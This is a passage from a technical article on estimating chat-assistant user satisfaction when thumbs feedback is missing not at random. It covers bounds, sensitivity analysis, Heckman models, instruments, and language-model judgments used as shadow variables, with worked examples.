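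*Multiple Robust Learning for Recommendation* likewise found that earlier doubly robust methods performed only about as well as weighting on these two datasets, and suggested inaccurate imputation as the reason. A 2025 paper, *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems*, nonetheless describes doubly robust methods as having shown superior performance. Much of the evidence comes from papers that introduce a new method and compare it with older ones. Differences of a few percent deserve caution, since Saito's results showed that on Coat, tuning the uncorrected model alone can matter as much as the correction.

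### A language model as the imputation model

A chat operator could use a language model to score every response in the log, including those that users didn't rate. The imputation model would take these scores as input and learn from the rated responses how scores relate to users' ratings.

*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) builds a doubly robust estimator using "persona" ratings, which come from prompting a language model to rate as a person of a certain age, gender or background would. It estimates how a system's actual users would rate it when the available ratings come from a different mix of people, some of whom declined to answer. The estimator adds a correction to the imputed ratings, weighted to account for both the different mix of people and the missing answers. In tests with simulated selection, its confidence intervals remained valid under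 stronger selection than those of competing methods. The method allows the chance of a rating being given to depend on the rater's recorded characteristics and on the content, but not on the rating itself.

*Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) studies missing user scores in conversations with a language model and explicitly assumes MAR. It shows how to calculate margins of error when ratings from the same user resemble each other. In the extreme case, if each user always gave similar responses the same rating, a hundred ratings from ten people would carry about as much information as ten ratings, and treating all hundred as independent would make the estimate look far too precise.

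If the operator chooses at random which responses to label, the propensities are known, and a judge that imputes the missing labels badly cannot bias the estimate. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) relies on nearly uniform random labelling to correct a judge's scores. Bad predictions can still make the estimate less precise, so *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) weights a language model's predictions by how informative they are.

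With volunteered clicks, the accuracy of the estimate depends on how much of the user's satisfaction the judge can detect. Suppose that in the running example a judge correctly classifies 90% of satisfied and 90% of dissatisfied responses, and that its verdict is otherwise unrelated to who clicks. It labels 74,000 responses satisfying. These received 720 thumbs up and 80 thumbs down, so the imputation model assigns them a 90% satisfaction rate. The other 26,000 received 80 thumbs up and 720 thumbs down, so it assigns them 10%. The overall estimate is 69%, much closer to the true 80% than the raw 50% is. A judge that is right 70% of the time gives an estimate of 55%, and one that is right 99% of the time gives 79%. The weighted correction changes none of these estimates if the propensities also depend only on the verdict.

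A judge that reads only the log can't distinguish two users who typed the same words and received the same answer but felt differently about it. Its advantage over an ordinary imputation model is that its standard for a good answer need not come from clicks. An operator who trusted the judge's estimate of satisfaction could report it directly, but would have to leave out the click-based correction, which would pull the estimate back towards the opinions of people who react. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) proposes using such scores instead as a weak form of "shadow variable", which is related to satisfaction but otherwise has no bearing on who reacts.

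## Can the logs alone show how feedback goes missing?

The logs alone cannot show how feedback goes missing. A log records how many users clicked thumbs up, thumbs down or neither, but very different satisfaction rates can produce the same counts. An operator can still calculate which satisfaction rates are consistent with the log, and how much an assumption about who reacts would narrow them down.

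### Two worlds, one log

World A in the table is the running example, in which dissatisfied users are four times as likely to click as satisfied ones. In World B, only half the users are satisfied, and satisfied and dissatisfied users both click 1.6% of the time.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 80,000 | 50,000 |
| Dissatisfied | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| e1 | 1% | 1.6% |
| e0 | 4% | 1.6% |
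| Thumbs up | 800 | 800 |
| Thumbs down | 800 | 800 |
| Silent | 98,400 | 98,400 |

In both worlds, each response has a 0.8% chance of a thumbs-up, a 0.8% chance of a thumbs-down and a 98.4% chance of silence. If users click independently, any given log is just as likely in one world as in the other, so no statistical test or model trained on the log can tell the worlds apart, however much traffic the operator collects. *Sequentially additive nonignorable missing data modeling using auxiliary marginal information* (2019) calls such pairs "observationally equivalent".

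The log supplies two independent numbers, the shares of thumbs up and thumbs down, but there are three unknowns:

p·e1 = 0.8%

(1 − p)·e0 = 0.8%.

Both equations hold for any satisfaction rate p between 0.8% and 99.2% if e1 = 0.8%/p and e0 = 0.8%/(1 − p). For example, a satisfaction rate of 20% with e1 = 4% and e0 = 1% would also produce the same log.

Propensities that depend on the outcome can be estimated by requiring the weighted ratings to add up to the known total. In the running example, that means 800/e1 + 800/e0 = 100,000. Both worlds satisfy this equation, World A with 80,000 + 20,000 and World B with 50,000 + 50,000. *A simple sensitivity analysis method for unmeasured confounders via linear programming* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) warns that such equations often fail to determine the propensities uniquely, even when the analyst assumes a logistic regression for them.

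Recording more about each response does not solve the problem, because the same construction works within every group of responses that share the same X. For any satisfaction rate among the silent users in a group, some propensities are consistent with both that rate and the clicks.

### Why a better fit does not settle the matter

An operator might fit one model that assumes MAR and another that assumes MNAR, then keep whichever fits the log better. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that this comparison cannot decide between the two assumptions in general. Starting from any fitted MNAR model, they construct a MAR model with exactly the same fit:

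1. Split the fitted model into what it predicts about the observed data and what it predicts about the missing values.
2. Keep the first part.
3. Replace the second part with what MAR implies, which is that missing values follow the same distribution as observed ones in cases that otherwise look alike.

Only the first part affects the fit, so the fit stays the same. Applying this procedure to World A keeps the 1,600 clicks and assigns the silent users the same 50% satisfaction as those who clicked, which produces World B. A test can still favour an MNAR model over a particular MAR model, but perhaps only because that MAR model was too simple.

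Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate this with a survey of 2,074 Slovenians, taken a month before the plebiscite on independence from Yugoslavia. Many answered "don't know" when asked whether they favoured independence or would attend the vote. The authorities would count not voting as a no. Two MAR analyses estimated the yes vote at 88% and 89%, while one MNAR model gave 78%. Two other MNAR models reproduced the observed answers exactly but filled in the missing ones very differently.

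The actual result was 88.5%, and Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for using MAR in the main analysis. But we know the answer only from the plebiscite. The result's agreement with MAR is also weak evidence about chatbot users, whose reasons for not clicking differ from a voter's reasons for answering "don't know".

### Assumptions that a log can contradict

Operators can test some assumptions about missing feedback against the logs. If feedback is missing completely at random, the share of responses that users rate must be the same in every recorded group, so a log in which daily users rate 3% of responses and occasional users rate 1% rules out that assumption.

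An operator can also check the assumption that e1 and e0 are the same for every topic. It implies that in each topic

thumbs-up rate/e1 + thumbs-down rate/e0 = 1.

If coding questions receive both thumbs up and thumbs down at higher rates than requests for poems, no single pair of propensities can satisfy this equation for both topics. But finding a pair that fits every topic does not prove that the propensities are the same across topics, since propensities that vary by topic can produce the same rates.

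Logs alone cannot disprove MAR itself. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, calls it "non-refutable", like any assumption only about the distribution of the missing values. Assumptions about the whole population may be refutable. In the running example, a claim that 99.5% of users are satisfied must be false, because 0.8% of responses received a thumbs-down.

When several variables have missing values, there may be more to test. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (Nabi and Bhattacharya, 2022) discusses a database of smoking habits and bronchitis diagnoses, both sometimes missing. Suppose that smoking status goes missing purely by chance, and that the chance of recording a diagnosis depends only on the smoking entry, including whether it is blank. With yes-or-no values, this model has seven unknowns and the observed data supply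 eight numbers, so the data can contradict the model, for instance by showing that whether smoking status is missing depends on the diagnosis.

The main question about user feedback is whether its value affects its chance of being recorded, and researchers often cannot test this. *Reconsidering Learning Objectives in Unbiased Recommendation with Unobserved Confounders* (Xiao, Chen and Wang, 2023) makes the same criticism of weighted and doubly robust recommenders, because researchers cannot check their central assumption in many real systems.

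### Worst-case bounds

Manski's approach begins with what the log shows and adds no assumption about silent users. By the law of total probability, satisfaction is

P(Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 | R = 1)·P(R = 1) + P(Y = 1 | R = 0)·P(R = 0).

In the running example, overall satisfaction is 0.5 × 1.6% + q × 98.4%, where q is the unknown share of silent users who are satisfied. It could be anywhere from 0.8%, if no silent users are satisfied, to 99.2%, if all of them are.

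These bounds are *sharp*, meaning that the log is consistent with every value between them and no value outside them. The distance between the bounds equals the share of missing feedback, here 98.4 percentage points, and more traffic with the same click rate would not reduce it. For ratings from one to five stars, *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* shows that this distance is four stars times the missing share. With 1.6% of responses rated, the average rating could lie anywhere in an interval 3.9 stars wide.

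Such bounds are more useful where feedback is common. If half the messages in some part of a log contained usable feedback, the range would be 50 points wide. For ordinary thumbs ratings, an operator who wants a useful answer has to make assumptions, and under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

### Limiting how much satisfaction matters

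Sensitivity analysis is a compromise between assuming nothing and assuming MAR. The operator decides how strongly satisfaction might affect clicking and calculates what follows. Because selection multiplies the true odds of satisfaction by e1/e0, dividing the odds among clicks by e1/e0 undoes it. If s is the share of thumbs up among clicks, satisfaction is

p = s / (s + (1 − s)·e1/e0).

In the running example s is 50%, which gives these ranges:

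| Allowed values of e1/e0 | Possible satisfaction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 1/2 to 2 | 33% to 67% |
| 1/4 to 4 | 20% to 80% |
| 1/10 to 10 | 9% to 91% |
| No limit | 0.8% to 99.2% |

World A is at the edge of the third row because its e1/e0 is exactly 1/4. If the operator had good reason to think that dissatisfied users are at least as likely to react as satisfied ones, they could cap e1/e0 at 1, and that row's range would become 50% to 80%.

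Sampling error matters much less. With 1,600 clicks, the 95% margin of error on the 50% is about 2.5 points. Allowing for this error would widen the 20% to 80% range by only about 1.5 points at each end.

### Other ways to write the same assumption

The formula above belongs to a *selection model*, which describes how satisfied users are and how satisfaction affects their chance of reacting. A *pattern-mixture model* describes how often users react and how satisfied those who react and those who don't are. Bayes' rule converts one model into the other. Van Buuren's textbook, in *Nonignorable missing data*, gives an example where 1.5% of people with a recorded measurement have a systolic blood pressure of 100, compared with 5.8% of those without one. Since 12.2% of people lack a measurement, about 2% of everyone has this pressure, and they have a 65% chance of having a recorded measurement.

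A pattern-mixture model keeps what the log can determine apart from what the operator has to assume. The log determines everything except P(Y | R = 0, X), the satisfaction of silent users. *Exponential tilting* fills this gap by adjusting the distribution among people who react:

P(Y = y | R = 0, X) = P(Y = y | R = 1, X) × exp(γy) / C(X).

The operator chooses γ, and C(X) makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting γ to zero gives MAR. For a yes-or-no outcome, exp(γ) is the odds of satisfaction among silent users divided by the odds among users who click. In World A, the odds are 79,200 to 19,200, or 4.125 to 1, among silent users and even among users who click, so exp(γ) is 4.125. This is close to e0/e1, which is 4, because clicks are rare.

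With star ratings, the formula above assumes that each extra star changes the chance of a missing rating in the same direction. That assumption would not fit LaunchCast's listeners, who said they were least likely to rate songs they felt neutral about, so an analyst would need a separate adjustment for each star value.

Causal inference has a related method, the *marginal sensitivity model*. Let π(X) be the propensity estimated from recorded features and π(X, Y) the true propensity, which may also depend on the outcome. The model limits how far their odds can differ:

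1/Γ ≤ [π(X)/(1 − π(X))] / [π(X, Y)/(1 − π(X, Y))] ≤ Γ.

With Γ = 1 the two are equal and the data are MAR. For larger Γ, each rating's correct weight, 1/π(X, Y), must lie between

1 + (1/π(X) − 1)/Γ and 1 + (1/π(X) − 1)·Γ.

In the running example, the estimated propensity is 1.6% and the smallest Γ that allows World A is about 2.56. Each click's weight then lies between 25 and 159. The weights must also add up to 100,000 responses, so the weights of a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down must total 125. If one is 25, the other is 100, so satisfaction can range from 20% to 80%, the same range as before.

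Without the requirement on the total, self-normalised weighting would give a range of 14% to 86%. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding*, note that an early method left out such a requirement and that later work derived the sharp bounds. They also contrast Γ, which compares a true propensity with the estimated one, with an older model by Paul Rosenbaum that compares the true propensities of people with different outcomes. Limiting e1/e0 resembles Rosenbaum's approach.

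### Choosing a range

Tang and colleagues point out that it is hard in practice to say how large a departure from MAR is plausible. An operator cannot get the plausible range from a log, but can look for evidence in several places.

Recorded features can help an operator judge how strongly satisfaction might affect whether users leave a rating. For example, if daily users are three times as likely to rate as occasional users, the operator can ask whether satisfaction is likely to matter more or less than frequency of use. Zhang and Zhao similarly use observed characteristics to calibrate their analysis. The comparison is only a guide, because an unrecorded influence could be stronger than every recorded one.

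Estimates from other systems also help. The figures Morandi and Viswanathan cite for one chatbot imply an e0/e1 of about 9.5, so an operator who considers ratios only up to four would need a reason to think their users behave differently.

*Real Effect or Bias?* (2023), a guide for medical researchers, recommends considering hidden influences while designing a study, when researchers can still collect more data to reduce the uncertainty. Fixing the range before seeing the results also prevents an operator from choosing one that protects a preferred conclusion.

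The operator can report the value at which the conclusion changes instead of defending a single range. Suppose a team wants to claim at least 70% satisfaction when half the clicks are thumbs up. Satisfaction of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, so the claim holds only if dissatisfied users are at least 2.33 times as likely to react as satisfied ones. Readers can then judge whether that is plausible. Zhang and Zhao trace this kind of sensitivity analysis to a 1959 article by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues, which was important in the debate over whether smoking causes lung cancer.

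### When a ranking survives

Worst-case bounds are almost useless for comparing two models. Manski suggests bounding a difference by subtracting the upper bound for one quantity from the lower bound for the other, and vice versa. For the first two models compared earlier, which satisfy 80% and 85% of users, this shows only that the second is between 98 percentage points worse and 99 percentage points better.

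Limiting e1/e0 to between 1/4 and 4 for each model still leaves wide ranges, 20% to 80% for the first and 26% to 85% for the second. But the overlap between these ranges does not mean that the comparison is hopeless, because what matters is how much e1/e0 *differs* between the two:

true odds ratio = odds ratio among clicks / ratio of the two e1/e0 values.

A ranking therefore holds as long as the lead in odds among clicks is larger than any plausible difference in e1/e0. The table shows this for the invented models and answers from earlier sections.

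| Apparent winner | Lead in odds among clicks | Winner's e1/e0, relative to the loser's | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model over first | 1.42 | 1 | Correct |
| Third model, with warm sign-offs, over second | 1.41 | 2 | Reversed |
| Flattering answer over plain | 3 | 8 | Reversed |

An operator would see only the lead in odds. For the first comparison, they could report that the second model is better unless its e1/e0 is more than 1.42 times that of the first. That claim might be convincing if the models write in a similar style, but less so if one is noticeably warmer.

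If the operator assumes only that each e1/e0 lies between 1/4 and 4, the two values could differ by a factor of 16, so only a lead larger than that would be safe. The limit can usually be tighter for two responses to the same prompt, because it has to cover only differences due to the responses themselves, such as tone and length. When building training data for a reward model, an operator could keep the pairs whose order holds under the chosen limit and treat the rest as undecided.

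### Training against the worst case

*Addressing Unmeasured Confounder for Recommendation with Sensitivity Analysis* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2022) builds the marginal sensitivity model into recommender training. The method accounts for hidden factors, such as a user's finances, that could affect both what a recommender shows and how the user responds. It lets each rating's weight vary within the limits set by Γ. With an estimated propensity of 5% and Γ = 2, for example, a rating that would normally have a weight of 20 can have any weight from 10.5 to 39. Training alternates between adjusting the weights within these limits to raise the loss and updating the recommender to lower it.

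For plain inverse propensity weighting, the exact worst case gives every rating its maximum weight, because squared errors are never negative. When propensities are small, this multiplies all the weights by nearly the same factor, Γ, and hardly changes their relative sizes.

A second version avoids this by comparing the recommender with an existing one, the benchmark. It multiplies each weight by the new model's error minus the benchmark's error. In the worst case, the weight is 39 for a rating that the new model predicts less accurately than the benchmark, and 10.5 for one it predicts more accurately. Copying the benchmark gives a loss of zero. If training brings the loss below zero, the new model is very likely to be more accurate than the benchmark over all user-item pairs, provided there is enough data and the true propensities lie within the limits. Ding and colleagues call this the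 "no-harm" property.

They tested both versions on ratings of randomly chosen items from Yahoo! R3 and Coat, and on similar data from a short-video platform. The table gives the AUC averaged over users.

| Method | Yahoo! R3 | Coat | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 0.654 | 0.661 | 0.659 |
| with worst-case training | 0.679 | 0.671 | 0.668 |
| with a benchmark as well | 0.681 | 0.682 | 0.675 |
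| Doubly robust | 0.663 | 0.669 | 0.661 |
| with worst-case training | 0.679 | 0.680 | 0.679 |
| with a benchmark as well | 0.680 | 0.677 | 0.683 |
| AutoDebias | 0.728 | 0.686 | 0.688 |
| with worst-case training | 0.733 | 0.689 | 0.696 |
| with a benchmark as well | 0.740 | 0.695 | 0.699 |

Worst-case training improved every method on every dataset, though often only slightly. AutoDebias, which learns its propensities from a small sample of random ratings, did better without worst-case training than either of the other methods did with it. Ding and colleagues also hid between 10% and 80% of the positive ratings in Yahoo! R3 to simulate stronger selection. Their methods outperformed the ordinary ones at every level, usually by the widest margin when the most ratings were hidden.

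These results do not show that logs alone are enough, because Ding and colleagues chose their settings using 5% of the random ratings. They leave estimating Γ from the data to future work. An operator without random ratings would have to pick Γ by judgement and could not check whether the resulting model was any better.

### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Zhang and Zhao report that worst-case models are commonly criticized because one unusual kind of case can determine Γ for all the others. Suppose half the clicks on every topic are thumbs up, and e1/e0 could be anywhere from 1/20 to 20 on topics that make up 2% of responses but stays between 1/2 and 2 on the rest. Applying the wider range to every topic puts satisfaction between 5% and 95%, while using the narrower range for the other 98% of responses puts it between 33% and 67%.

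Zhang and Zhao propose limiting the average squared ratio of the estimated propensity to the true one, so that rare extremes count for less. In their simulated example, this gave a lower bound much closer to the truth than the worst-case model did.

*PUID* (Li, 2026) gives each user-item pair its own Γ, calculated from how well recorded features predict which items a user encounters. This assumes that hidden features are informative in proportion to recorded ones, which cannot be confirmed from a log. Γ also grows when recorded features predict well, although Li argues elsewhere in the paper that hidden influences should matter less in that case.

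Bounds can also be too narrow. *Removing Hidden Confounding in Recommendation* argues that worst-case training is valid only if the true propensity is within the chosen distance of the estimated one. An operator who reduces Γ to get a more useful answer may exclude the true propensity.

Manski defends wide bounds because they show how little the data reveal, and because people who disagree about the assumptions can still agree on the bounds. Narrowing them requires more information or another assumption. For example, in partly simulated tests on customer-service dialogues, *AI-Generated Measurements* used a language model's scores to narrow its bounds by about 89%, assuming that the scores had no further connection with who responded. Wide bounds may also be enough to make a decision. If an operator would withdraw a feature only when fewer than 15% of its users were satisfied, bounds of 20%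 to 80% would be a reason to keep it.

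## Which added assumptions or variables can recover the missing values?

The running example has three unknowns, the satisfaction rate and the two click rates, but the log contains only two numbers. An operator could recover the missing values with an assumption about how satisfaction is distributed, an instrument, or a shadow variable. All three replace MAR with another assumption that the operator can't confirm from the log. Shadow variables probably suit deployment logs best, because an operator can compute one from the text of every response, including those that got no reaction.

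### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman worked on the problem that wage data cover only people who have jobs. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, which *Econometrica* published in 1979, describes such data with two equations:

wage = X₁β₁ + U₁

inclination to work = X₂β₂ + U₂.

X₁ and X₂ are recorded features, and U₁ and U₂ stand for everything unrecorded. The data include a person's wage only if their inclination to work is above zero. For a chat assistant, the first equation would describe a satisfaction score, and the second would describe the user's inclination to rate.

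If U₁ and U₂ are correlated, the average wage among people who work is

X₁β₁ + E(U₁ | U₂ > −X₂β₂).

An ordinary regression on working people leaves out the last term, so Heckman treats selection as an omitted-variable problem. Leaving it out can make a feature that affects only selection seem to affect the outcome. For example, having children influences whether a woman takes a job, so children may appear to lower wages in data on working women even if they have no such effect.

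Heckman then assumes that U₁ and U₂ follow a joint normal distribution. With U₂ scaled to a variance of one, the omitted term equals a constant times the *inverse Mills ratio*,

λ = φ(X₂β₂) / Φ(X₂β₂),

where φ is the height of the normal curve and Φ the area to its left, which here is the probability of being observed. The correction takes three steps:

1. Predict from recorded features who gives a rating, using a probit model, which assumes a normal U₂.
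2. Calculate λ for every rated response.
3. Regress the ratings on their features and λ together. The coefficient on λ measures the selection, and the other coefficients are free of it.

The inverse Mills ratio grows as responses become rarer, from 0.80 when half of users rate to 2.50 when 1.6% do. If satisfaction and the inclination to rate had a correlation of −0.3, the average rating at a 1.6% response rate would be about 0.75 standard deviations too low.

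The third step works poorly when the same features drive both satisfaction and rating. The regression can then separate λ from the features only because λ is curved, but λ is nearly linear at low response rates. Between 1% and 3%, it stays within 0.002 of a straight line in X₂β₂. The ratings would therefore look almost the same whether a feature made users happier or more willing to click. The model needs an instrument, a variable that appears in X₂ but not in X₁.

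Without one, the estimate depends on the assumed normal distribution. The model treats a lopsided distribution of ratings as evidence of selection, although satisfaction itself may be lopsided. Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng (2015) warn in *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random* that assuming a normal outcome and a logistic curve for the chance of responding may not determine the answer. Suppose satisfaction, Y, has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the log-odds of rating are Y − ½. The observed ratings would be exactly the same if mean satisfaction were 1 and the log-odds of rating were ½ − Y. Happier users are more likely to respond in the first case and less likely in the second. The logistic curve is very similar to the curve in Heckman's model, so an estimate that depends on which of the two is used deserves little trust.

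D'Haultfoeuille and Maurel (2009), in *Another Look at the Identification at Infinity of Sample Selection Models*, propose a method that doesn't need an instrument. They assume that recorded features stop affecting whether the data include an outcome as that outcome becomes extremely large, and they show that this can be tested. The method may suit earnings, which have no upper limit, but a thumbs-up has no extreme values.

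### Instruments

An *instrument* is a variable that affects whether people give feedback but not how satisfied they are. Suppose the operator shows a larger feedback button to a random half of users. If the button itself doesn't please or annoy people, randomisation makes the two groups equally satisfied on average, so any difference in their ratings must come from who chose to respond.

What the operator learns depends on which users click only when the button is larger. In the table, satisfied users click the ordinary button 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 4% of the time, as before.

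| | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Thumbs up among the extra clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary button | 0.8% | 0.8% | – |
| Larger button adds 2 points to both click rates | 2.4% | 1.2% | 80% |
| Larger button doubles both click rates | 1.6% | 1.6% | 50% |

If the larger button deters nobody, the extra clicks show how satisfied the newly persuaded users are. Their satisfaction matches overall satisfaction in the second row, where the button persuades the same share of satisfied and dissatisfied users. In the third row, it persuades a larger share of the dissatisfied users, and the extra clicks are as misleading as the original ones. The operator does not know which case applies, because nobody observes the satisfaction of users who stayed silent.

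An operator who assumes only that the two groups are equally satisfied can bound satisfaction, which must lie within the worst-case ranges for both buttons. In the third row, the range is 0.8% to 99.2% for the ordinary button and 1.6% to 98.4% for the larger one, so the instrument narrows the range by less than two points. The combined range is never wider than the share of silent users in the group that responds more, so an instrument helps most if it gets nearly everyone to respond. Asking randomly chosen users for a rating might achieve a much higher response rate than a larger button.

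Combining an instrument with Heckman's model gives a single estimate. Suppose the button raises the response rate from 1.6% to 8% and the average rating from 3.0 to 3.2 stars. λ falls from 2.50 to 1.86, so its coefficient is about −0.31, and the corrected average is 3.0 + 0.31 × 2.50, or about 3.8 stars. The instrument provides evidence of selection, but extending the estimate from an 8% response rate to everyone depends on the assumed normal curve.

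Useful instruments may also be hard to find in an existing log. *A New Instrumental Method for Dealing with Endogenous Selection* (d'Haultfoeuille, 2008) argues that the usual approach is likely to fail when the outcome directly drives selection. If satisfaction largely determines who clicks, a recorded variable that predicts clicking will probably be related to satisfaction too. The paper suggests reversing the requirement and looking for a variable that is related to the outcome, and to selection only through the outcome.

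### A neutral check that recovers the answer

Statisticians now usually call such a variable a shadow variable, though some papers use "nonresponse instrument". Writing it as Z, the two requirements are:

- *Exclusion*: once satisfaction and the covariates are fixed, Z is unrelated to whether the user gives feedback.
- *Relevance*: Z is related to satisfaction among cases with the same covariates.

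Miao and colleagues describe a study of children's mental health in Connecticut in which teachers' assessments were often missing, perhaps because of what the teachers would have reported. Every child also had a parent's report. A parent's view is probably related to the teacher's but unlikely to affect whether the teacher fills in the form, given what the teacher thinks of the child.

For the chat assistant, suppose an automatic check reads each conversation and records whether the user's problem was solved. It returns "solved" for 90% of satisfied users and 30% of dissatisfied ones. The log then contains:

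| Check | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 720 | 240 | 77,040 |
| Not solved | 80 | 560 | 21,360 |
| All | 800 | 800 | 98,400 |

Let a be the number of silent satisfied users for each thumbs-up, and b the number of silent dissatisfied users for each thumbs-down. Exclusion means that a and b are the same in both rows, so

720a + 240b = 77,040

80a + 560b = 21,360.

The only solution is a = 99 and b = 24, which gives click propensities of 1% for satisfied users and 4% for dissatisfied users. The 800 thumbs up therefore represent 80,000 satisfied users, and the estimated satisfaction rate is 80%, which is correct. The check also rules out World B, in which half of users were satisfied and both groups clicked at a rate of 1.6%, because that world would have produced only 59,040 silent "solved" cases.

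The operator does not need to know the check's accuracy beforehand. The check returns "solved" for 90% of users who clicked thumbs up and 30% of users who clicked thumbs down. Under exclusion, the same rates apply to silent users with the same opinions. The check returns "solved" for 78.3% of silent users, so 80.5% of them must be satisfied.

Imputation from the same check gives the wrong answer. Among users who clicked, 720 of the 960 with a "solved" result are satisfied, or 75%, compared with 12.5% of those with a "not solved" result. Applying these rates to everyone gives an estimate of 61%. Selection by satisfaction distorts the share of satisfied users within each result, but under exclusion it does not distort the check's results among equally satisfied users. For the same reason, the language-model judge's labels, which gave an estimate of 69% when used for imputation, would give 80%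 when used as a shadow variable.

Miao and colleagues explain the general yes-or-no case by counting unknowns and equations. The joint distribution of satisfaction and the check has three unknowns, and the propensities add two. The observed data provide five independent equations for these five unknowns. Relevance ensures a unique solution. If the check returned "solved" equally often for satisfied and dissatisfied users, the two equations for a and b would contain the same information.

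### Completeness

For a five-star rating, there are five unknowns, one for each star value. A yes-or-no shadow variable provides only two equations, so many solutions fit. *Completeness* is the condition that the shadow variable distinguishes the outcomes well enough to leave just one solution. *Nonparametric Estimation of Path-specific Effects in Presence of Nonignorable Missing Covariates* (2024) explains that the shadow variable must vary as much as the missing variable does. It uses a diagnosis of alcoholic hepatitis as a shadow variable for unreported drinking.

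Suppose the check returns "solved" for 30% of one-star responses, 60% of four-star responses and 90% of five-star responses. Silent users who would all give four stars then produce the same 60% rate as an equal mix of one-star and five-star users, whose average rating is three. A check with five possible results could tell the two groups apart, as long as no star value's pattern of results is a mixture of the others' patterns.

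When the outcome is continuous, a yes-or-no shadow variable is not enough, but a continuous one often is. Miao and colleagues prove this for outcomes that equal some function of the shadow variable plus noise, where the size of the noise may also depend on the shadow variable. The result holds for normal noise and several other kinds, and it requires no model of why data are missing. They conclude that identification is not a problem in many familiar situations. However, Beppu and Morikawa later showed that completeness can fail in simple models when either variable is continuous. Bücker (2026) discusses their paper in *The price of a weak shadow variable*.

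### Doubly robust versions

Imputation and weighting can also be combined under MNAR with a shadow variable. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2015), in *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random*, divide the problem into three models:

1. The joint distribution of the outcome and the shadow variable among people who responded.
2. The chance of responding at one reference value of the outcome, such as "dissatisfied", for each set of covariates.
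3. The *odds ratio*, which describes how the odds of not responding change with the outcome.

With enough data, the estimate is right if the odds-ratio model and at least one of the other two models are correct. The odds ratio is the exp(γ) from the sensitivity analysis above, and equals 4.125 in the running example. The operator had to choose its value in that analysis, but can estimate it with a shadow variable.

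The odds-ratio model must be correct. If satisfaction affects clicking differently for coding questions and poems, but the operator assumes one ratio for both, getting either of the other two models right won't correct the estimate. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen offer tests for those other two models, which add a parameter to each and check whether its estimate is close to zero. They acknowledge that these tests can detect some errors but not all.

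### The price of a weak connection

A shadow variable can meet every formal requirement and still be nearly useless. Suppose the check returns "solved" for 62% of satisfied users and 58% of dissatisfied ones. With unlimited data, the equations would still give 80%, but with 1,600 clicks the estimate has a standard error of about 36 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the original check.

Bücker studies this problem by varying how strongly the shadow variable is related to the outcome. In one set of simulations, the correlation between the shadow variable and the unexplained part of the outcome was only 0.05. With 8,000 cases, standard 95% confidence intervals for the effect of the outcome on responding contained the true value about 90% of the time. Intervals from a method designed for weak shadow variables contained it 95% of the time, but only 7% of them had limits at both ends. The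 rest were correctly unbounded in at least one direction, because the data could not rule out arbitrarily strong selection in that direction.

He also reexamines a study of consumer credit that he co-wrote in 2013. A German bank had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, so the researchers knew who repaid only among those 4,000. They used the number of months at the applicant's current address as a shadow variable because, of all the recorded characteristics, it was the least related to acceptance. It was almost unrelated to repayment too. The estimated odds of acceptance were 939 times as high for good borrowers as for otherwise similar bad ones, with a rough 95% range from 1.6 to about 630,000. None of the bank's 13 recorded characteristics was a usable alternative.

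Bücker proves that this was to be expected. If a lender's score uses a characteristic to predict repayment, the characteristic affects acceptance directly and violates exclusion. If the characteristic doesn't improve the score, it is probably only weakly related to repayment, unless it matters in a way the score cannot represent. Chat users don't choose when to click by optimising a formula, so an operator need not face the same dilemma. But the study gives operators a reason not to choose a shadow variable on the grounds that it fails to predict who responds. In the worked example, users click on 1.2% of "solved" responses and 2.9% of the others, because satisfied users click less. A search for variables unrelated to clicking would reject this valid check and accept random noise.

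### Language models as weak shadow variables

In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong use a language model to assess each conversation and treat its answer as a *weak shadow variable*. They keep the exclusion assumption but drop completeness, so the result is usually a range rather than a single value. They use "weak" to mean that completeness may fail, whereas Bücker uses it to mean that the variable is only slightly related to the outcome.

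For star ratings, their method has one unknown per star value, which is the number of silent users for every user who gave that rating. These numbers can't be negative, and they must reproduce how often each assessment occurs among silent users. A *linear program*, a standard method for optimising under constraints, finds the lowest average rating allowed, and a second finds the highest. In the yes-or-no example above, both would return 80%. With several assessments, the operator can impose all their constraints at once, which can only narrow the range.

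The researchers tested the method on 3,300 Chinese customer-service dialogues from the online retailer JD.com. Outside annotators had rated every dialogue from one to five, so they knew the true average rating. To simulate which customers would leave a rating, the researchers randomly picked one of 2,000 written profiles of people for each dialogue and asked a language model playing that person how likely they would be to respond.

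The shadow variables came from 12 other prompts, each combining one of three viewpoints with one of four questions. A language model took the view of the particular customer (using the same profile), a typical customer, or a neutral service auditor. It then assessed overall quality, how well the service had handled the request, or whether the customer had achieved their goal. The fourth question was a yes-or-no version of the one about the customer's goal. The experiment covered all 12 prompts, with three models writing the assessments and three simulating the responses.

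The average range was 0.23 stars wide, compared with 2.05 stars without a shadow variable. Its midpoint was off by 0.06 stars on average. For each pairing of models, that error was 26% to 49% smaller than the error of the best competing single estimate. The competing methods included a Heckman model and ordinary imputation.

| Prompt | Average width in stars |
|---|---|
| Neutral auditor | 0.222 |
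| Typical customer | 0.240 |
| The particular customer, with profile | 0.255 |
| Yes or no: goal achieved | 0.162 |
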